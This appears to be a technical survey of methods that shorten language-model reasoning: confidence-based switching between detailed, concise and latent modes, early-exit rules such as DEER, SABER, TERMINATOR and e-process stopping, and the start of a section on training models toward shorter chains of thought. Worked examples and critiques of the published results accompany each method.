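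θ* = θ + α · Δθ

where Δθ is the adapter and α its strength. At α = 0 the model reasons in detail as before, and at α = 64 it reasons concisely. The software can change α at any token.

In the first version of the paper, Lu and colleagues describe this as control of length for each request "without retraining", which is true only once the base model has its own adapter. A few decoding settings then adjust the trade-off between accuracy and length, and a service could offer them to customers as a single slider. The slider would set how readily the model goes into detail, and the model's own signals would determine where it does so.

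The signal is token confidence. At each position the software takes the k most probable next tokens and computes

c_t = −(1/k) Σ log p_t(v_j), summed over j = 1 to k

The minus sign can make this look like a measure of doubt, but c_t is high when most of the k candidates are very improbable, which happens when one candidate has nearly all the probability. With k = 3, a peaked distribution of 98%, 1% and 1% gives

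c_t = −(ln 0.98 + ln 0.01 + ln 0.01) / 3 ≈ 3.1

and a flat distribution of one third each gives −ln(1/3) ≈ 1.1. The thresholds in the experiments are much higher, between 12 and 22, because candidates further down a real model's list have tiny probabilities.

Lu and colleagues also show that

c_t = log(k / s_t) + D_KL(U_k ‖ q_t)

Here s_t is the total probability of the k candidates, and the second term, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the distribution among them (q_t) is from uniform (U_k). As long as s_t is close to 1, c_t measures only how peaked the distribution is, but when s_t is small, c_t can be high even if the distribution is flat. With k = 3, for example, a distribution spread evenly over 1,000 tokens gives 6.9, which would count as more confident than the peaked example. A larger k makes this rare.

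Single tokens are noisy, so the controller averages over the last m tokens:

C_t = (1/m) Σ c_j, summed over j = t − m + 1 to t

The main experiments use m = 16. The model starts in detailed mode, and the following rules apply from there:

- If C_t rises above an upper threshold τ_high, the model switches to concise mode.
- If C_t falls below a lower threshold τ_low, the model switches to detailed mode. The software also deletes the last window of text, and the model writes it again in detail.
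- After any switch, the model stays in the new mode for at least m tokens.

Engineers call the use of two thresholds hysteresis. A thermostat, for example, turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, so that small fluctuations around 20 don't keep switching it on and off. The deletion, or rollback, is there because confidence falls only after the model has begun the difficult passage in concise mode.

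In a small example, k = 3, the window is three tokens, τ_low = 1.8 and τ_high = 2.4. The model has been in concise mode for a while, and its first three confidences are 3.1, 3.0 and 2.9.

| Position | Mode | c_t | C_t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | concise | 2.9 | 3.00 | no change |
| 4 | concise | 1.5 | 2.47 | no change |
| 5 | concise | 1.2 | 1.87 | no change |
| 6 | concise | 1.3 | 1.33 | below 1.8, so return to position 4 in detailed mode |
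| 4 again | detailed | 1.6 | – | minimum stay |
| 5 again | detailed | 2.0 | – | minimum stay |
| 6 again | detailed | 2.4 | 2.00 | minimum stay |
| 7 | detailed | 2.7 | 2.37 | still below 2.4, no change |
| 8 | detailed | 3.0 | 2.70 | above 2.4, so switch to concise mode |

A rule based on single tokens would have switched at position 4. The average falls below the threshold two tokens later, and the rollback makes up for the delay.

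### What switching costs

Changing α changes the model's keys and values, so each mode needs its own KV cache. When the model switches modes, it can reuse what it cached the last time it was in the new mode, but it has to process the tokens written since then. Lu and colleagues estimate that this prefill takes about as long as one or two decoding steps. On problems from AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B switched 66 times and wrote 8,873 tokens on average, so these prefills would add at most 1.5% to the decoding time.

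Memory is a larger concern, because a server that reuses both caches has to store both, which can nearly double the cache for each request. The first version of the paper proposes avoiding this by restricting the adapter to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Such an adapter shortened reasoning almost as much as one on all layers, whereas an adapter on the keys and values alone had little effect. The paper concludes that both modes could then share one cache. This can only be approximately right, because changing a feed-forward layer alters the input to every later attention layer, and therefore its keys and values.

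The rollbacks also use tokens. The model alternates between two modes, so about half of the 66 switches lead into detailed mode, and each of those deletes 15 or 16 tokens. This discards about 500 tokens per AIME response, or 6% of the reported length. The reported counts probably omit these tokens, since the published algorithm removes them from the text it returns, the formula for total latency has no term for them, and the paper gives no separate count. Including them would reduce the saving on AIME from 26% to about 22%. Lu and colleagues also measured the actual running time, which includes the discarded work, and it fell on all four of their main benchmarks.

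### What the thresholds and the window do

To test the thresholds, Lu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on MATH-500 with τ_low at 12, 15, 18 and 20, keeping τ_high two points above it. These τ_low values correspond roughly to the bottom 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of windows by confidence. As the thresholds rose, the model wrote more of its response in detailed mode and the response got longer. They recommend low thresholds for quick answers and high thresholds for robustness.

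They also argue that the thresholds need little tuning, because the distribution of window confidence looks similar across models and benchmarks. This sits awkwardly with another of their findings, which is that the controller reacts strongly to the benchmark:

| | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens in detailed mode | 53.82% | 40.83% | 31.17% | 28.93% |
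| Mode switches | 66 | 38 | 21 | 13 |

If the confidence distributions were really the same across tasks, fixed thresholds would select about the same share of tokens in each. Small differences in the low-confidence tail may be enough to change that share, especially as the model stays in detailed mode until confidence has clearly recovered. Detailed mode may also prolong itself, since the model's confidence is low when it writes exploratory text full of "maybe" and "wait". In either case, the published distributions can't be used to predict response length on a new kind of task.

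The window over which entropy is averaged has to be long enough to smooth out noise and short enough to track changes in the solution. Entropy, −Σ p log p, is zero when one token is certain and rises as the probability spreads out. The first version of MixReasoning switched whenever the entropy of a single token crossed a threshold. In the later version, Lu and colleagues found that this lowered accuracy because isolated spikes broke up coherent passages. Moderate windows did better, and very large ones smoothed away too much.

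Other work also favors averaging. *REWIND* (2026) compared right and wrong responses to MATH-500 questions. The mean entropy of a response separated them with an AUROC of 0.746, meaning that a randomly chosen wrong response had a higher mean than a randomly chosen right one about three times in four. The highest single entropy had an AUROC of only 0.677. But *Unified Data Selection for LLM Reasoning* (2026) warns that averaging over a long sequence hides local difficulties, which a controller has to find.

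With a window of 16, the decoder switches modes every 100 to 170 tokens on average, so it typically stays in one mode for about a paragraph. The minimum stay can therefore rarely determine how long it remains in a mode.

### Does it matter where the detail goes?

Mixing two modes could save tokens even if the detailed passages were badly placed. Lu and colleagues tested this by replacing the switching rule while keeping both modes. Random switching changes mode at arbitrary positions, reversed switching switches to detailed reasoning when confidence is high, and keyword switching does so when the model writes "Wait", "Hmm" or "Alternatively". Three more rules use other measures of the same next-token distribution. The table gives Qwen3-8B's accuracy in percent, with mean tokens in brackets.

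| Switching rule | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, always detailed | 64.67 (11,975) | 92.30 (5,104) | 95.45 (2,403) |
| Random | 43.67 (8,936) | 90.34 (4,073) | 94.32 (1,687) |
| Reversed confidence | 38.33 (9,343) | 87.40 (3,213) | 93.33 (1,974) |
| Keywords | 60.17 (9,083) | 91.85 (3,849) | 95.16 (2,013) |
| Entropy | 64.17 (9,784) | 91.85 (4,467) | 95.38 (1,498) |
| Highest probability | 63.33 (10,384) | 92.15 (3,984) | 95.65 (1,787) |
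| Gap between top two tokens | 63.83 (9,987) | 91.95 (4,109) | 95.93 (1,918) |
| Window confidence | 67.33 (8,873) | 92.76 (3,483) | 95.88 (1,389) |

The comparison with random switching is the best evidence for the method. On AIME, switching by window confidence scored nearly 24 points higher than switching at random, or about seven of the 30 problems, while using almost the same number of tokens. Reversing the confidence signal scored even lower than random switching. So on hard problems it matters a great deal where the detailed reasoning goes, and confidence is a useful guide to where to put it. On the easier benchmarks, window confidence beat random switching by only one or two points.

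The evidence for window confidence in particular is much weaker. Entropy scored within 3.2 points of it on AIME, or about one problem, and within a point on the other two benchmarks. Window confidence used fewer tokens than the alternatives, but part of that difference may come from tuning, because each signal's thresholds also affect length. These results don't show how MixReasoning compares with rival methods at equal compute.

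The comparisons also leave out the simpler rule of switching only once. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tracked a model's uncertainty about its answer during a solution. The uncertainty stayed high and then dropped abruptly, about a third of the way through on easy problems and just past the middle on hard ones. If most solutions consist of a search followed by routine execution, reasoning in detail until the drop and concisely afterwards might provide much of the benefit of 66 switches.

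Switching also doesn't determine when the model should stop. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, a question about a short walk south and east, MixReasoning cut the response from 2,216 tokens to 941. But after finding the right distance of 1.25 miles, the model still went over the directions again and recalculated the distance with a right triangle. Stopping rules are meant to remove such repeated checks.

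### Switching between written and latent reasoning

Two related methods respond to low confidence in the opposite way. Where MixReasoning has the model write more, they have it stop choosing words for a while. Shi, Asi and colleagues (2025), in *SwiReasoning*, switch between ordinary written reasoning and latent reasoning. A model represents each token as a vector, called an embedding. In written reasoning, the software samples one token and feeds its embedding back into the model. In latent reasoning it feeds back a weighted average of all the embeddings:

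ẽ_t = Σ p_t(v) · e(v), summed over the vocabulary

If the model gives 60% to "sine" and 40% to "cosine", the next input is a blend of the two in those proportions, so both possibilities stay open. But models don't see such blends in training, and a long latent passage can drift into noise. Purely latent reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on five benchmarks from 78.91% to 77.45%.

*Thinking in Uncertainty* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same rule to models that reason about images. Its method, latent entropy-aware decoding (LEAD), is meant mainly to reduce hallucinations, including statements that contradict the picture. At the start of each latent passage, LEAD also mixes in a "visual anchor", the average embedding of the special tokens that mark an image in the input.

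| | MixReasoning | SwiReasoning | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | mean confidence over 16 tokens | entropy of the current token | entropy of the current token |
| Compared with | two fixed thresholds | entropy at the last switch | entropy at the last switch |
| Response to low confidence | detailed text | latent reasoning | latent reasoning and visual anchor |
| Minimum stay | 16 tokens in either mode | 512 in text, none in latent | 128 in text, none in latent |
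| Limit on switches | none | set by the user | 5 |
| Training | one adapter per model | none | none |

The minimum stay applies only to written passages, which need time to develop a line of argument, whereas a latent passage that continues after the model's confidence has recovered only adds noise. The limit on switches reduces overthinking. As a SwiReasoning run approaches this limit, the software inserts the end-of-thinking marker when the model next returns to text. Once the run exceeds the limit, the software makes the model give a final answer.

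With no token limit, SwiReasoning raised average accuracy over ordinary sampling by about two points on each of four models. However, Shi and colleagues chose some of the settings on the same benchmarks. For Qwen3-1.7B, they reported 62.88%, compared with 60.20% for ordinary sampling, using the best of five window sizes. The other four sizes scored between 60.98% and 61.74%, a gain of 0.8 to 1.5 points. The method is also sensitive to how much of the end-of-thinking marker's embedding the software blends in when the model leaves latent mode. A small change in the proportions moved accuracy on AIME 2024 from 14.17% to 45.42%.

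Shi and colleagues also report that SwiReasoning was 57% to 79% more efficient on average under limited budgets. They define efficiency as accuracy divided by tokens, the inverse of tokens per correct answer. Both measures can favor short answers even when they are much less accurate.

Much of LEAD's improvement seems to come from the visual anchor. On VStar, a benchmark of questions about images, R1-Onevision-7B scored 66.5% without LEAD, 67.5% with switching alone, and 71.2% with both switching and the anchor. On MMHalu, which rates answers from 0 to 6 for freedom from hallucination, the corresponding scores were 3.52, 3.59 and 3.80. Xu and colleagues found the same pattern in a second model. The switching rule also determines when to apply the anchor, so it may contribute more than the gains from switching alone.

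### Does low confidence mark a hard step?

All three methods assume that a model is less confident where the reasoning is harder. There is good evidence that the two are related. Zhu and colleagues found that entropy rises sharply at the segment where an error begins. *Scaling Reasoning Hop Exposes Weaknesses* (2026) reports higher entropy for wrong predictions than for right ones at key steps, in four models and seven kinds of task. But the AUROC of about 0.75 in *REWIND* leaves a lot of overlap, and it is for whole responses, which provide much more information than a 16-token window.

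One reason for the overlap is that low confidence can come from wording. Suppose a model is about to draw an obvious conclusion and gives 25% each to "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore". This is the lowest confidence possible with k = 4, even though the choice doesn't affect the argument. Much of an entropy signal comes from such words. *Adaptive Entropy-Sparing for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy were mostly markers such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", with few technical terms. According to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy add almost nothing to average entropy, so the average works as a rough count of transition words.

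The signal can still be useful, because transition words often appear where the reasoning can change direction. Xu and colleagues observed that hallucinations tend to follow these words, and that masking high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than masking others. In Lu and colleagues' keyword test on AIME, three cue words were enough to recover most of the gap between random switching and window confidence. The remaining seven-point gap suggests that confidence carries information beyond those cues, though a longer list of words might have closed some of it.

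*Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) separates harmless ambiguity from real error by combining entropy with the probability of the correct token. That works in training, but a controller can't do it during decoding because the correct token isn't available.

Confident errors are a more serious problem, because they don't trigger a switch. If a model writes 17 × 24 = 418 with near certainty, it continues in concise mode, although the product is 408. In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) describe a larger version of this, which they call committed failure. The model settles on a wrong approach early, and from then on its uncertainty reveals little about whether the answer will be right. In these cases, a classifier predicted failure better from the early part of the response than from the whole response. In other cases, uncertainty built up throughout, and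 the whole response was the better predictor. The predictions of this two-part account held in 20 of 23 combinations of model and dataset.

Zhu and colleagues' results are somewhat more favorable to controllers, since entropy stayed elevated in the invalid segments after the first error. They studied one model with 1.5 billion parameters, while Thoria and colleagues covered nine models, including much larger ones. How often a model is confident on a wrong path probably depends on the model and the task. MixReasoning starts every response in detailed mode, which helps, but the model can leave that mode after 16 tokens if it is confident.

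Fixed thresholds are also weak because the same confidence reading can mean different things early and late in a solution. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) found that the average gap between a model's token-based confidence and its actual accuracy grew from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth. Lu and colleagues list sensitivity to calibration among the limitations of their first version. Zhu and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold in their controller, GUARD, which compares each new step's entropy with the entropies earlier in the same response. When it detects a spike, it tries three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average entropy. The comparison helps with the drift in calibration, but choosing the lowest entropy would also favor a confident mistake over a correct step with lower confidence.

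Even a well-timed switch may not repair an error already in the text. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026), four open-weight models not specialized for long reasoning corrected fewer than 40% of errors, even when told where the errors were. Deleting the faulty passage, as MixReasoning does, is therefore a sensible precaution. When Zhu and colleagues restarted failed solutions from the last valid segment, more than 20% reached the right answer in at least one new attempt, but the researchers knew where the error was. A 16-token rollback removes the error only if confidence falls within about a sentence of it.

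## Letting the decoder stop: early exit when the answer has settled

Mode switching changes how much a model writes at each step, but the model can still check an answer long after reaching it. Early exit ends the reasoning once a signal suggests the answer will not change.

The strongest case for early exit is that a model often reaches its final answer, right or wrong, well before it stops reasoning. In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) located the first point in finished chains of thought at which the model reached the answer it eventually gave. They then cut the chains at various places and made the model answer. Accuracy stopped improving at about the point where the model first reached its final answer. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B did so within the first 70% of its tokens in 93% of chains.

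Late reasoning can also do harm. *SABER* (Cheng, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows one response in which Qwen3-8B found the right answer early and later replaced it with a wrong one, and another in which it found the right answer but kept checking until it ran out of tokens.

Early exit saves less on hard problems. On AIME 2025, about a third of Qwen3-8B's reasoning chains reached their answer only in the last fifth of the chain. Stopping early is also riskier than stopping late. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports that answers taken before the model's uncertainty dropped were right less than 20% of the time, compared with more than 60% for answers taken afterwards.

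### Signals from trial answers

During decoding, a controller can't know which answer the model will finally give. Most methods therefore interrupt the reasoning and request a trial answer. DEER, a 2025 method by Chenxu Yang and colleagues, does this in four steps, which *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) sets out:

1. The model reasons until it reaches a transition point, such as the word "Wait".
2. The software appends a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes one.
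3. The software takes the highest probability at each token of that answer and averages them.
4. If the average exceeds a confidence threshold, the reasoning ends. Otherwise the software discards the trial answer and the model continues.

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.9. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 averages 0.97, so the model stops reasoning. An answer with probabilities of 0.98, 0.60 and 0.97 averages 0.85, so the model continues.

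Qwen3 models tend to be overconfident in their trial answers, according to *When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026). DEER therefore stops them only if they also generate the end-of-thinking marker on their own after the trial answer. On MATH-500, using the marker alone gave higher accuracy than using confidence alone.

Dynasor, by Yichao Fu and colleagues, bases the decision to stop on agreement between answers rather than on confidence. In the version that Nagle and colleagues tested, it requests an answer every 64 tokens and stops after eight matching answers in a row. This guards against a lucky guess, but the eighth match comes 448 to 512 tokens after the answer has settled.

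EAT, by Xi Wang and colleagues, can stop a model's reasoning without first generating a complete answer. It inserts the end-of-thinking marker, measures the entropy of the next token, and ends the reasoning once a smoothed version of this entropy has levelled off. The entropy can be misleadingly low when two competing answers begin with the same token.

### The course of confidence over time

DEER stops when the model is confident, so it can't stop runs in which the model never becomes confident, and these use many tokens. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026) found in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* that Qwen3-4B's wrong responses to AIME problems averaged more than 25,000 tokens, compared with 12,000 for correct ones.

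Their method, CoDE-Stop, adds a second reason to stop. It records the confidence c_i of the trial answer at each step and computes a degeneration score:

D_k = Σ w_i · v_i, summed over i = 1 to k

The indicator v_i is 1 if 2c_i − c_{i−1} < 0.55 and 0 otherwise. The left side is the confidence the next step would have if the last change repeated. A fall from 0.80 to 0.65 gives 0.50, which counts as unstable, while a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 gives 0.65, which doesn't.

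The weight is w_i = 1 + ln(T_k / T_i), where T_i is the token position of step i. By token 10,000, an unstable step at token 1,000 has a weight of 3.3, compared with about 1 for a recent step. Early steps get more weight because confidence tends to rise over time even in wrong responses, so late confidence is a poor guide to whether a response is right.

Reasoning stops when confidence reaches a threshold that rises from 0.90 to 0.95, or when D_k reaches a limit τ. The second rule saves tokens on runs that are probably failing but does not improve their answers. Hosseini and colleagues tuned τ on 40 competition problems and scaled it for each benchmark by the average number of reasoning steps on that benchmark.

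### Stability under a challenge

SABER checks whether the model keeps its answer when its reasoning is challenged, rather than waiting for several answers to agree. When the model writes "Wait", the software makes two copies of the reasoning so far. It adds a neutral request for the answer to one copy and a statement that the previous reasoning was incorrect to the other. The model then writes four short answers from each copy.

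The software then measures how far the two sets of answers overlap (SC) and how close their average confidences are (CS):

SC = Σ min(f_n, f_a) / Σ max(f_n, f_a), summed over the different answers

CS = exp(−3 · |P_n − P_a|)

f_n and f_a count how often an answer appears in the neutral and the adversarial branch, and P_n and P_a are the average confidences. Reasoning ends when α · SC + (1 − α) · CS exceeds 0.90 or 0.95, depending on the model.

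Suppose all four neutral answers are 42, and three of the four challenged answers are also 42 but one is 17. Then SC = 3/5 = 0.6. The score is at most 0.72 with α at 0.7 and at most 0.88 with α at 0.3, the two values in use, so a single mismatch between the branches prevents an exit. But if both branches split evenly between 42 and 17, SC is 1, and the rule treats the model as stable even though its answers are divided.

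### A trained exit predictor

TERMINATOR stops the reasoning without requesting trial answers. Nagle and colleagues attach a small classifier, made of one transformer layer and a prediction head, to the model's last layer. At every token, the classifier estimates the probability that the final answer has already appeared in the reasoning. The software inserts the end-of-thinking marker when more than half of the last ten estimates exceed 0.7.

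To train the classifier, the researchers sampled about 110,000 chains from each model and had a second model mark where each chain first reached its final answer. A manual check of 30 chains confirmed 29 of the positions. The second model failed on about a quarter of Qwen3-8B's chains, which the researchers dropped. Those chains had a median length of 5,691 tokens, compared with 3,037 for the rest, so the classifier learned mostly from shorter reasoning. On AIME and GPQA problems, its estimates often rise gradually, without a clear exit point.

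Sampling and labelling took about 1,416 GPU-hours, and each new model needs its own classifier. Nagle and colleagues estimate that if the classifier saved 30% of the tokens, it would recover that much compute after about 200,000 requests with 16,000-token chains.

### What the 2026 methods save

| Method | Models | Benchmarks | Tokens saved | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoDE-Stop (April) | Qwen3-4B and 14B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Nemotron-8B | AIME 2024–25, MATH-500, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond | 19–43% | −1.5 to −5.2 |
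| TERMINATOR (March) | Qwen3-8B and 14B, Ministral-3-8B and 14B | AIME 2025, MATH-500, HumanEval, GPQA | 31–36% | −1.7 to about −6 |
| SABER (August) | Qwen3-4B and 8B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024–25, AMC 2023, MATH-500, GSM8K, OlympiadBench, GPQA-Diamond | 27–37% | +0.3 to +1.2 |

Each range covers a method's averages for its different models, and the savings for CoDE-Stop and SABER subtract the tokens used in trial answers. The averages don't show some large losses of accuracy. CoDE-Stop cut Qwen3-14B's tokens on GPQA-Diamond by 63%, but accuracy fell from 65.2% to 54.2%. TERMINATOR lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 74.4% to 69.4%, while on the coding benchmark HumanEval it saved 30% of the tokens with no loss of accuracy.

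SABER is the only one of the three whose average accuracy didn't fall, but two choices in the experiment favor it. Cheng and colleagues limited responses to about 16,000 tokens, so some of the gain may come from chains that would otherwise have hit the limit without an answer. They also chose α separately for each model and dataset, which can affect whether SABER improves accuracy. On OlympiadBench, Qwen3-8B scored 59.0% with full reasoning, 61.5% with SABER at an α of 0.3, and 58.4% at an α of 0.7.

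Results for the older methods vary even more between papers. For Qwen3-14B on AIME 2025, Nagle and colleagues report about 28% accuracy with DEER, while *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports 68.9%. Full reasoning scored 79.9% and 71.7% respectively, so most of the gap must come from how each team ran DEER. The extra condition for Qwen3 models is one possible cause. A new method's lead over DEER is weak evidence that it is better unless the comparison shows that DEER was working properly.

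### The cost of trial answers

A single trial answer takes little compute because it reuses the KV cache of the reasoning so far. The software only has to process a short prompt and decode a few tokens. The total compute depends on how often the software requests trial answers and how many it requests each time.

In Hosseini and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-4B, DEER's trial answers added only 118 tokens to an average of 6,176. Think or Not, a method that searches over several candidate answers at the end of every sentence, shortened the reasoning from 8,344 tokens to 6,595. But its trial answers brought the total to 11,668, 40% more than full reasoning.

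SABER's trial answers made up 3.8% of all generated tokens on average. Raising the number of answers per branch from four to 32 increased their share on MATH-500 to 22.7% but improved accuracy by only 0.4 points.

Frequent checks can use up most of the saving. In *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes*, Lee, Han and Kim (2026) prompt the model for an answer after every paragraph, which adds 45% to 85% to the tokens of the original chain. If the checks are evenly spaced, stopping early saves tokens only if it happens before 69% of the chain with the 45% overhead, or before 54% with the 85% overhead.

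TERMINATOR avoids trial answers, but its classifier lowered Qwen3-8B's generation speed by 10.8%. Because the reasoning was shorter, the average time for a MATH-500 problem still fell from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. That test ran one request at a time, so it doesn't show the gain on a busy server.

### From thresholds to error rates

All these methods depend on thresholds that someone has to choose. When Hosseini and colleagues tried four thresholds for EAT on 20 AIME problems, accuracy ranged from 20% to 70%. Repeated checking makes the choice harder. If each check independently had a 1% chance of a false alarm, a controller that checked 100 times would raise at least one in 63% of chains.

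Conformal Thinking, another 2026 method, uses labelled examples to choose a threshold that meets a target error rate. The guarantee holds only for questions similar to those examples. Two other approaches borrow from sequential analysis, the branch of statistics for data examined as they arrive.

*Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* treats stopping as change-point detection. It assumes that the entropy H_i of successive trial answers follows one distribution, f₀, while the model is exploring and another, f₁, once the answer has settled. The CUSUM algorithm adds up the evidence for the second:

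Z_i = ln[f₁(H_i) / f₀(H_i)]

S_i = max(0, S_{i−1} + Z_i), starting from S_0 = 0

The controller ends the reasoning when S_i reaches a threshold h. A reading three times as likely under f₁ as under f₀ adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to S_i. With h = ln 100 ≈ 4.6, the controller needs five such readings in a row. A brief dip in entropy produces one or two, and the high-entropy readings after it lower the total toward zero.

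If the model never leaves the exploring phase, the average time until a false alarm is at least e^h steps, which is 100 steps in this example. That average still allows many early false alarms. If the chance of one were the same at every step, 39% of chains would have one within 50 steps. The bound also assumes that f₀ and f₁ are correct and that readings within a phase are independent. But the researchers estimated the distributions from 100 chains, and successive readings depend on each other because they share most of their context. The paper cites a result that CUSUM still detects a change under such dependence, but this is a weaker guarantee than the e^h bound.

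Averaged over three models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA-Diamond, CUSUM scored 63.1% with about 12,400 tokens, compared with 64.3% and 13,800 for full reasoning. The token saving of about 10% is much smaller than those in the table, though these benchmarks are harder on average.

### E-processes and Ville's inequality

Lee and colleagues' method, CES, limits the probability of a false alarm over the whole chain. It is easiest to understand as a gambler who bets against a null hypothesis, which here is that the signal shows no systematic rise. The gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and can't go into debt. After t bets the wealth is

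E_t = (1 + λ_1φ_1)(1 + λ_2φ_2) … (1 + λ_tφ_t)

Here φ_i is the evidence at step i, between −1 and 1, and λ_i is the share of wealth the gambler bets before seeing φ_i. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of φ_i, given everything so far, is zero or less, so no betting strategy makes a profit on average.

An e-process is a non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and whose expected value under the null hypothesis is at most 1, whatever rule determines when to stop. Ville's inequality then gives

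P(E_t ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α

For a 5% error rate, α is 0.05 and the threshold is 1/0.05 = 20. To see why, suppose the gambler quits when their wealth reaches 20, and let p be the probability that this ever happens. The expected wealth on quitting is at least 20p, because the other outcomes can't be negative. It is also at most 1, so p is at most 1/20. This bound covers all steps together, so the controller can check any number of times.

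In CES, φ_t is the gap between the current signal s_t and its slow moving average e_t:

e_t = 0.05 · s_t + 0.95 · e_{t−1}

φ_t = s_t − e_t

The bet is the sum of past φ values divided by one plus the sum of their squares, with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 0.5.

The following invented trace shows these rules applied to a signal that jumps to 0.95 for one paragraph, falls back to 0.20, and settles at 0.95 from paragraph 8. It leaves out the smoothing that CES applies to the raw signal.

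| Paragraph | Signal | Moving average | φ | Bet | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.98 |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.23 | −0.03 | 0.43 | 0.95 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| 9 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 1.61 |
| 12 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 3.48 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 8.36 |
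| 20 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 17.29 |
| 21 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 20.31 |

A simple threshold of 0.9 ends the reasoning at the spike in paragraph 4. CES bet nothing on that paragraph because nothing before it had suggested a rise. Even at the maximum bet, one reading multiplies the wealth by at most 1.5, so going from 1 to 20 takes at least eight readings. This caution delays the stop until 13 paragraphs after the signal has settled. At a 1% error rate the threshold is 100, and the same trace would run to paragraph 35.

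A signal that is high from the start never rises above its own moving average, so it produces no evidence, even when the question is easy. CES therefore works best with a signal that has to rise, namely the number of successive trial answers that agree, divided by eight and capped at 1.

CES runs a second e-process on falls in the signal. If this process reaches its threshold first, the controller ends the attempt and passes the question to a fallback.

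Lee and colleagues tested three models on four mathematics benchmarks and included the trial answers in their token counts. Full reasoning reached an average accuracy of 72.6%. CES without the option to give up reached 69.0% with at most 80% of the tokens, and the best version of Conformal Thinking reached 68.3% using 50 labelled examples per setting.

### When the settled answer is wrong

If the signal doesn't tend to rise above its moving average, Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α. It doesn't bound the probability that the answer is wrong, because a model can grow steadily more confident in a wrong answer. The signal then does rise, and the test correctly detects the rise and stops decoding.

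The measured error rates are far above α. With α at 0.1, 26% of all runs stopped early with a wrong answer when full reasoning would have given the right one. With α at 0.01, 13% did. Among runs that full reasoning would have got right, the rates were 36% and 19%. Lee and colleagues also derive a looser bound for signals that drift upward, α · c, where c is an upper bound on the expected final wealth. For stopping with an answer, their measured values of c range from 158 to 1,118. These values put the bound above 1 even with α at 0.01, so it doesn't limit the error rate.

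The best reply to the objection comes from Nagle and colleagues' definition of the ideal exit. If the model would have given the same wrong answer after 10,000 more tokens, stopping early saves those tokens and loses no accuracy. Stopping early does harm only when later reasoning would have corrected the answer. TERMINATOR's training labels mark where the chain's final answer first appears, so any correction comes before the labelled exit. The classifier can still misjudge that point. On MATH-500 it tended to stop too early in the few chains whose answer appeared after 70% of the tokens, which needed the longest reasoning.

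Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement and steady confidence can each accompany a wrong answer, so their test requires both under a challenge. On OlympiadBench, answers in successful runs became more resistant to the challenge as the reasoning went on, while answers in failed runs stayed unstable on average. This supports using the test to filter out doubtful answers, but the test can't catch a wrong answer that the model maintains in both branches.

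Hosseini and colleagues respond by giving early instability more weight, but DEER's rule can still end a high-confidence run before the degeneration score has any effect. Lee and colleagues advise anyone who needs a strict limit on wrong answers to add a calibration step to CES. That step would require the labelled examples that CES was designed to do without.

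## Shortening reasoning by training

Mode switching and early exit both add something to decoding, such as trial answers, a second cache or a threshold that someone has to tune. In long-to-short compression, developers instead take a model that reasons at length and train it to give shorter chains of thought. The trained model needs nothing extra at decoding time and runs on any serving software, and every request takes less compute, even if the caller never changes a setting.

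Training can also change what a model uses its tokens for, which a cutoff can't do. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens. The original model used 453 tokens to understand the problem and reached the limit before it found its mistake. After training, the model used 166 tokens on that step and answered correctly.

There is some evidence that models can already reason briefly without losing accuracy. In *O1-Pruner*, Luo, Shen and colleagues (2025) sampled 512 solutions to each of 64 math problems and sorted each problem's solutions into four groups by length. Marco-o1 was right 81.1% of the time in the shortest group and 75.3% in the longest. QwQ-32B was about equally accurate in both, at 44.9% and 45.3%. If shorter solutions are about as accurate, training only has to make the model produce them more often.

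Much of the current work descends from five recipes published in 2025.

### Imitating short solutions

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning on short correct solutions. *CoT-Valve* (Ma, Wan and colleagues, 2025) trains a LoRA adapter this way, as MixReasoning later did for its concise mode. Setting the adapter's strength between 0 and 1 gives reasoning lengths between those of the original and fine-tuned models, and setting it above 1 makes the reasoning shorter than any training example.

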